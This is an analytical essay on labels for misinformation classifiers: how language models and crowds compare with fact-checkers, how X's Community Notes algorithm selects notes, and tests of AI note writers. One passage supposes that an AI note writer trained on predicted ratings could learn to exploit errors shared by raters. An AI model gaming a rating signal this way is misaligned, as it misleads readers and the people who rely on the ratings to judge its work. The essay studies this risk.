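Language models already agree with fact-checkers almost as often as fact-checkers agree with each other. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts on X. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. An earlier version of that study, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and found a larger gap. The Grok bot on X agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, compared with 64.0% between fact-checkers.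 Grok-3 dates from early 2025, so current models may well do better.

Models do much better when they are given the evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, in which supplying good evidence helped. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked sentences from news summaries against the original articles, and its labels matched human labels for 94% of 880 sentences. Two people who separately labeled a subset of the sentences agreed 87% of the time. But that task only requires deciding whether a document supports a sentence, and for new misinformation the hard part is finding a reliable document.

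A model's labels can be unsafe to train on even when they mostly agree with experts' labels, because the model's errors may depend on features of the claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that models made more mistakes on factual statements and in languages that are less common in their training data. When one model labels all 3,000 articles in a training set, its quirks affect every article of the relevant kind, and the classifier will learn them. If thirty fact-checkers divided those articles at random instead, each person's quirks would affect only a hundred articles and act much like random noise.

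Using several models only partly solves this problem. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), six models sorted election posts into categories such as conspiracy and speculation, and 34 Mechanical Turk workers labeled 1,000 of the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the best combinations of models scored 0.70 and the best sets of human labels scored 0.62. This comparison doesn't show which labels would train a better misinformation classifier, because the categories weren't true and false, and the models could agree more because they share more errors.

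Language models are less prone than people to the kind of error in the publisher example. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three language models rated the reasoning in comments on news headlines, and cues about the source biased the people more. A developer worried that raters distrust unfamiliar publishers could compare the raters' labels with a model's and have experts check the articles on which they differ.

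An older example shows that even poor model labels can contain useful information. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 judged 20 true and 20 false headlines. It identified 90% of the false headlines, but called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about 65%. Its accuracy was 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong. But it was unsure far more often about true headlines than false ones, so "unsure" was a strong sign that a headline was true, and counting it as "true" would have given an accuracy of at least 80%.

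### How test labels can decide the winner

A developer comparing two sets of training labels also has to choose labels for the test. In the publisher example, the classifier trained on biased labels was right 50% of the time, and the one trained on labels with random errors was right 80% of the time. If the same biased raters labeled the test set, the less accurate classifier would score higher, because it would agree with 70% of their labels and the other with only 54%.

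Some published comparisons of label accuracy are hard to interpret. *Fake News Detection* (2024) reports that GPT-4 labels reviewed by people are more accurate than labels based on an article's source. Its best model had an F1 score of 89.7% with the GPT-4 labels and 83.6% with the source labels. But each version of the model was tested on the kind of label it was trained on, and the two versions were tested on different articles. The GPT-4 labels were easier to predict, which could be true even if they were less accurate.

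The choice of raters can reverse a finding about who shares fake news. t'Serstevens and colleagues used their ratings to predict how different kinds of people would judge each tweet, then weighted the predictions to simulate a crowd representative of the United States. Democrats shared less fake news than the average user when the researchers used the simulated crowd's judgements, but Republicans shared less when they used only Republicans' judgements.

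Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, rather than scoring it against the majority vote of a panel. Suppose 55% of people find each of 60 articles misleading, and 5% find each of another 40 misleading. A classifier that calls everything misleading agrees with a random person 35% of the time, while one that calls nothing misleading agrees 65% of the time. Against the majority vote of a very large panel, however, the first scores 60% and the second 40%, because the vote labels all 60 articles misleading even though opinion on them was almost evenly split.

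Their argument works best when there is no single right answer, or when missing an obvious case is worse than missing a borderline one. For factual questions where every mistake matters equally, they prove that no panel, however large, is guaranteed to rank two classifiers correctly. They consider such questions uncommon, partly because missing an obvious case usually does more harm.

Scoring a misinformation classifier against individual raters seems doubtful, because it gives the most credit for catching false stories that few readers will believe, such as one that 90% of raters recognise. A false story that fools most raters may do far more damage, but this scoring can penalise the classifier for catching it. A platform should therefore also test its classifiers on a smaller set of stories that later evidence has shown to be true or false, including some that at first fooled both the lay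 raters and the experts.

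## Crowd judgements on working platforms

In an experiment, researchers decide which items each rater sees and whether raters can see one another's answers. On most platforms, volunteers choose what to rate and read what other volunteers have written before rating it. Facebook and X both built systems on lay judgements but made nearly opposite choices about how much of this to control.

### Paid reviewers and volunteers

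Facebook's Community Review kept most of the controls of an experiment. Silverman (2019) announced it as a pilot in the United States in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster*. Software flagged posts that might be false, and Facebook sent them to paid contractors, who identified each post's main claim and searched for sources that supported or contradicted it. For a post reporting a celebrity's death, for example, they might find a report that the celebrity was performing later that day. Professional fact-checkers then used the contractors' collective assessment to decide which posts to review.

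The polling company YouGov found that the contractors reflected the range of American Facebook users, including their politics. According to Nieman Lab (2020), Allen and colleagues worked with the Community Review team on a study of 207 articles. That study is probably the best public evidence on how such a crowd performs, although its raters, unlike the contractors, did no research.

X's Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes, usually with links to sources, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes appear under the posts.

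| | Community Review | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Paid contractors | Volunteers |
| Who chooses the posts | Facebook | The volunteers |
| What raters judge | Whether other sources support the post's main claim | Whether a note is helpful |
| Evidence | Whatever each rater finds | The note and its links, plus anything else the rater looks up |
| Result | Advice to professional fact-checkers | A note under the post, or no note |

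When volunteers choose which posts to check, they spread their effort very unevenly. Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022) examined the first eight months of Birdwatch in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*. Most of its 15,445 notes had fewer than five ratings. The most active volunteer had written notes on 656 tweets and was the only person to have written one on 643 of them. Even with thousands of volunteers on a platform, a particular post can therefore be judged by only one or two people.

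Volunteers who rate the same note also read the same argument and can follow the same links. A persuasive but mistaken note could therefore mislead them all, much as shared links seem to have misled participants in the experiment by Resnick and colleagues.

### How the algorithm chooses notes

If X simply counted votes, whichever political side had more volunteers would decide which notes appeared. The algorithm instead estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's viewpoint. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

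$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, and $i_u$ is higher for raters who are generous to every note. The note's term, $i_n$, is higher for notes that people rate well whatever their viewpoint. The last two symbols are the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the scores have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

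The software looks for the values that best predict all the ratings. It has no data on who is on the left or the right, but Li and Bakker note that raters' viewpoint scores on X closely match political ideology. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for a note to appear: its own term must be at least 0.40, and its viewpoint score must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose the baseline is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous. Four in five raters lean left, with a viewpoint score of −1, and the rest lean right, with a score of 1. The table shows what happens to three notes, ignoring some finer details of the calculation.

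| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint score | Note's own term | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.4 | 0.20 | No |
| Accurate, neutral note | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Wrong but convincing note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

A simple vote would barely distinguish the first two notes. The algorithm distinguishes them easily because it attributes the left's enthusiasm for the partisan note to viewpoint. But it gives the highest score to the wrong note, which both sides like.

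This is an attempt to subtract opposed group offsets, the errors that whole groups of raters share on an item. Suppose a note deserves a rating of $q$, the left's offset is $c + d$ and the right's is $c - d$. The viewpoint scores account for $d$, so the result no longer depends on which side has more raters. The result is still $q + c$, and data on how the two sides disagree cannot separate the note's merit, $q$, from their shared error, $c$.

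The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a version of this problem in which two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a minority. That prejudice can serve as the "bridge" between them, leading both to approve a harmful note about the minority.

The algorithm also captures only one kind of disagreement at a time. An expert who advised the Board explained that a country might have a clear divide between liberals and conservatives, while its volunteers mostly disagreed about a football star. The algorithm would then learn the football divide, because that best explains the ratings.

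Even on X, a single viewpoint score seems insufficient. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note a second score. This improved the model's predictions of ratings not used to fit it, while a third score added little. They interpret the second score as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and find it largely independent of left-right politics.

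Among notes that barely divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. This gap doesn't prove that X is withholding good notes, because the notes' own terms were low in both versions of the model, and Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some of these notes may be less helpful. But if most raters distrust health agencies, an offset of this kind could count against an accurate note that cites one, and a model with only a political axis wouldn't show why.

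The number of ratings matters as well, because the fitting procedure pulls every note's own term towards zero. Laprevotte shows that this has roughly the same effect as giving each note nine worthless ratings to start with:

$$i_n \approx \bar{r}\,\frac{k}{k+9}$$

Here $k$ is the number of real ratings, and $\bar{r}$ is the average of the part of those ratings that the other terms don't explain. A note with an average of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note with an average of 0.5 needs 36. This is a sensible guard against a few early enthusiasts, but a good note fails if too few people rate it. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that met the algorithm's other main conditions, Laprevotte found that about a third had a high enough average but too few ratings.

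### What a missing note means

Raters on Community Notes judge whether a note is helpful, which includes more than accuracy, so a "not helpful" rating doesn't mean the note is wrong. They can reject an accurate note because the post is an opinion or a joke and doesn't need one. Meta built its own version from X's published algorithm, and its raters can give reasons such as whether a note is relevant, easy to understand and neutral in its language.

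X's rules also prevent it from displaying any note that confirms a post. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming such posts, and X displayed none of them. Only 3.3% of the posts carried a displayed note, but among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated nearly half false. Grok makes many mistakes, but hardly enough to explain this gap. A developer who treated every post without a note as true would therefore train on many wrong labels.

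The notes look accurate where scientists have checked them. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes an audit of 205 randomly chosen notes about COVID-19 vaccines, written in the year after December 2022. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. About half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and most of the rest cited news stories or fact-checks.

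Allowing only for sampling error, the true share of accurate notes is between about 94% and 99%. That is impressive, but vaccines are unusually well researched, and volunteers writing about breaking news have much less to cite. Saeed and colleagues compared Birdwatch with professional fact-checks on 2,208 tweets that both had covered, across a wider range of topics. The crowd's results were comparable to the experts' in most settings but inconsistent on some topics.

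Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that X displayed 10.0% of 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that 11.5% were displayed in a larger dataset. The most active 10% of writers produced 58% of the notes. Published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, though another study cited by the Oversight Board gives 26 hours. A few very late notes can raise these averages, but even 26 hours is too late for most of a post's audience. Neither *Consensus Stability* nor *Timeliness* could count the misleading posts that nobody corrected.

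### Why hard claims go without notes

A low display rate would do little harm if the rejected notes were mostly bad or concerned trivial posts, but *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) offers evidence of a more worrying pattern. The study used 2,250 posts about vaccines that volunteers had flagged as misleading between January 2024 and June 2025. Survey participants, who saw no notes, rated how believable each post was and how hard it would be to fact-check.

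Only 5.0% of the posts that seemed hardest to check had received a displayed note, compared with 9.3% of the easiest. Volunteers had written notes on hard and easy posts equally often, but the best note on the hardest posts then received nearly 25 fewer ratings than the best note on the easiest. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not rise, so raters seem to have avoided these notes rather than opposed them.

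Claims that were harder to check also tended to be more believable. Posts that were both hard to check and plausible received notes only 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.5% for easy ones. The theory of shared errors predicts that a large crowd will often be wrong about convincing falsehoods. On Community Notes, the crowd can fail earlier because too few people vote.

The evidence for laziness is decent but not conclusive. Only about 155 of the 2,250 posts had a displayed note, so the comparisons rest on small numbers. Notes on harder claims also cited fewer sources, and some may have failed because they were worse. The researchers tested another explanation, that the hardest claims were more often true, by having GPT-4.1 check every post. It did not judge the harder posts significantly more likely to be true.

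If plausible falsehoods usually lack notes, a classifier trained on displayed notes will learn from many examples of crude falsehoods and few of convincing ones. For a developer, this systematic label noise would be particularly harmful.

### Verdicts that change once people see them

X recalculates a note's score as new ratings arrive, then locks its status two weeks after the note was written. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely than others to disappear, and notes on science and economics were less likely.

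To find out why, the researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note first appeared. The number of ratings rose by 39% overall, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters whose past ratings resembled those of the note's writer became more favourable, while raters with opposing records became less favourable. The opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours, but their ratings matter because the algorithm requires agreement between opposing sides.

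When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that these notes disappeared mainly because of polarised rating, not poor quality. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since removing a note's critics was likely to raise its score anyway, and a larger audience may also spot real mistakes. Their finding that opponents turned against notes with high-quality sources is better evidence of partisanship.

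A note's status can change after it appears, so a developer who downloads the data that day will record some verdicts that the crowd soon reverses. It would be better to wait until the two weeks are over. Even a stable verdict doesn't necessarily reflect many independent judgements, because coordinated groups can rate notes strategically.

### A crowd that reads fact-checks

Volunteers often draw on professional fact-checking. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that about 33% of notes link to at least one fact-checking source. The Oversight Board's review of research on X also lists professional fact-checkers among the most cited sources in published notes. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* reports that notes cite X itself and Wikipedia even more often.

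This makes it harder to compare crowds with experts. If a volunteer finds a PolitiFact article and summarises it, and fifty raters approve the summary, the crowd's verdict will match PolitiFact's. The match is useful evidence that the volunteers could find and recognise a good fact-check, but not that fifty lay raters would have reached the same answer without it. If PolitiFact was wrong, the crowd has probably repeated the error.

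However, the crowd does not always repeat what fact-checkers have already said. Saeed and colleagues found that volunteers sometimes reached a correct verdict far sooner than professionals did. A better test of the crowd's own ability would use only notes written before any fact-check existed and compare them with what fact-checkers later concluded.

### Ratings as a signal for AI

By October 2026, the public Community Notes data contained more than 235 million ratings, far more than any researcher could afford to buy. This makes the ratings tempting as training data. In 2025, for example, Li, De and colleagues proposed training a model to write notes that earn high predicted ratings.

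A model built to please both sides would also pick up the errors they share. In the earlier example, the two sides' ratings leave $q + c$, the note's merit plus a shared error. Suppose a developer generates many drafts and keeps those with the highest predicted scores. If merit and shared error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance across drafts, only half of the improvement in score will be an improvement in merit. If the shared error has three times the variance of merit, only a quarter will be. Training a writing model on these scores could be worse, because the model may learn to produce drafts that exploit the error.

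A model trained to judge helpfulness can still be useful. Laprevotte describes work by De and colleagues that combines several existing notes into a "supernote" and uses such a model to score the candidates. In a small experiment, people found supernotes more helpful than the best-rated existing note, but this again does not show whether the supernotes were more accurate.

Li and Bakker tested an AI note writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026. Their system searched the web and X, and wrote a note if it found enough evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

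The AI did worse than human writers on the simplest measure, the share of notes that X displayed (13.1% against 18.0%). But X lets AI writers work only on posts that enough users have already flagged, so people usually wrote their notes first. The algorithm penalises notes with few ratings, and the median AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

Individual ratings favoured the AI's notes, by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among politically neutral raters. The advantage was smaller among raters further from the centre, especially on the right, and posts about AI-generated content showed little or no advantage. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes still averaged higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. This comparison is fairer, though a rater may have judged the second note using information from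 the first.

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports much more favorable display rates. It covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

Part of the gap arises because AI accounts can only submit notes that call a post misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes said a post was not misleading and so could never be displayed. Excluding those notes raises the human display rate to about 10.8%. The choice of posts probably matters more. X displayed 18.0% of human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study, twice the human rate in the R Street data. AI writers seem to work on posts where any decent note is more likely to be displayed, so the R Street figures don't show that their notes are twice as good.

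The R Street Institute also reports that, among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful. This comparison excludes notes that too few people had rated, but the AI and human notes still concern different posts. Neither these figures nor the field test's ratings measure accuracy. To test an AI system using ratings, a developer needs the same raters to judge competing notes on the same posts, and somebody else to check the facts.

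AI notes also depend on professional journalism and fact-checking. R Street found that they often cite Reuters, AP, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. The Oversight Board worries that AI writers trained on similar data will reason in similar ways and crowd out other perspectives. Meta has told the Board that it doesn't plan to let AI accounts submit notes, although people may use AI to help write theirs.

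### What the platforms' data cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from records of what volunteers chose to do. Researchers can compare posts with similar audiences or notes on the same post, but they can't be sure that the people who rated one note resemble those who skipped another. A note may have failed because it was wrong or dull, or because nobody saw it in time. The records also contain no independent verdict on most posts, so researchers can't tell from them how many misleading posts the system missed.

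X or Meta could answer these questions quite easily by assigning random posts and notes to random volunteers, hiding other people's verdicts, and asking about accuracy and helpfulness separately. Fact-checkers could research the same posts without seeing the notes. This design would restore the main strengths of Community Review while keeping the volunteers.

### Meta and the fact-checkers

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its expert fact-checking programme in the United States with crowd-written community notes. Fact-checkers' ratings can lead Meta to show a post to fewer people, whereas a note only adds context. Notes can also appear on posts that fact-checkers don't cover, including opinions and statements by politicians.

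The Oversight Board lacked detailed data on Meta's American programme, so it did not evaluate the programme and relied mostly on research about X. But it doubts that notes alone can deal with harmful misinformation, because they are few, late and dependent on reliable outside sources. It cites an analysis of five accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in Southport, England. Only one of their 1,060 posts at the height of the riots received a note.

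Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says in *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* that it and other fact-checkers concentrate on the most harmful claims, which Community Notes is not designed to do. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* mostly saw notes as a useful addition for simple or low-stakes claims, and wanted professionals to investigate the contentious ones.

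Defenders of crowds can fairly reply to complaints about speed that professional fact-checks are slower than the average note. Laprevotte cites research on the 2022 American midterm elections in which the median professional fact-check appeared four days after a false story first emerged. Once displayed, a note can also reduce engagement with a post. Wack and colleagues cite an estimate of 46% fewer later reposts and 44% fewer likes. Some of the experts and studies that the Board consulted also defend the low display rate as the result of a high standard, since requiring agreement keeps out partisan and badly sourced notes.

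That defence is reasonable for the notes that appear, but it doesn't help the people who see an uncorrected falsehood. The strongest argument for keeping fact-checkers is that the crowd cites their work. Even if volunteers are faster and just as accurate, they would have less to cite if fact-checkers lost their funding. According to media reports cited by the Board, Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers abroad for 2026, but with less money.

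Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times. In a September statement about Meta's Latin American test, the Oversight Board (2026) urged the company to release data on the US programme before expanding it, and not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. In *Community Notes PAO*, its reply to the Board's earlier opinion, Meta says it already tracks many of the risks the Board listed.

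Meta's published figures give little indication of how well its notes work. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that 1.4 million American contributors had produced just over 50,000 published notes in a year and a half, or about one for every 28 contributors. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026, but that number doesn't measure how accurate the notes were, how late they came, or how many misleading posts never got one.
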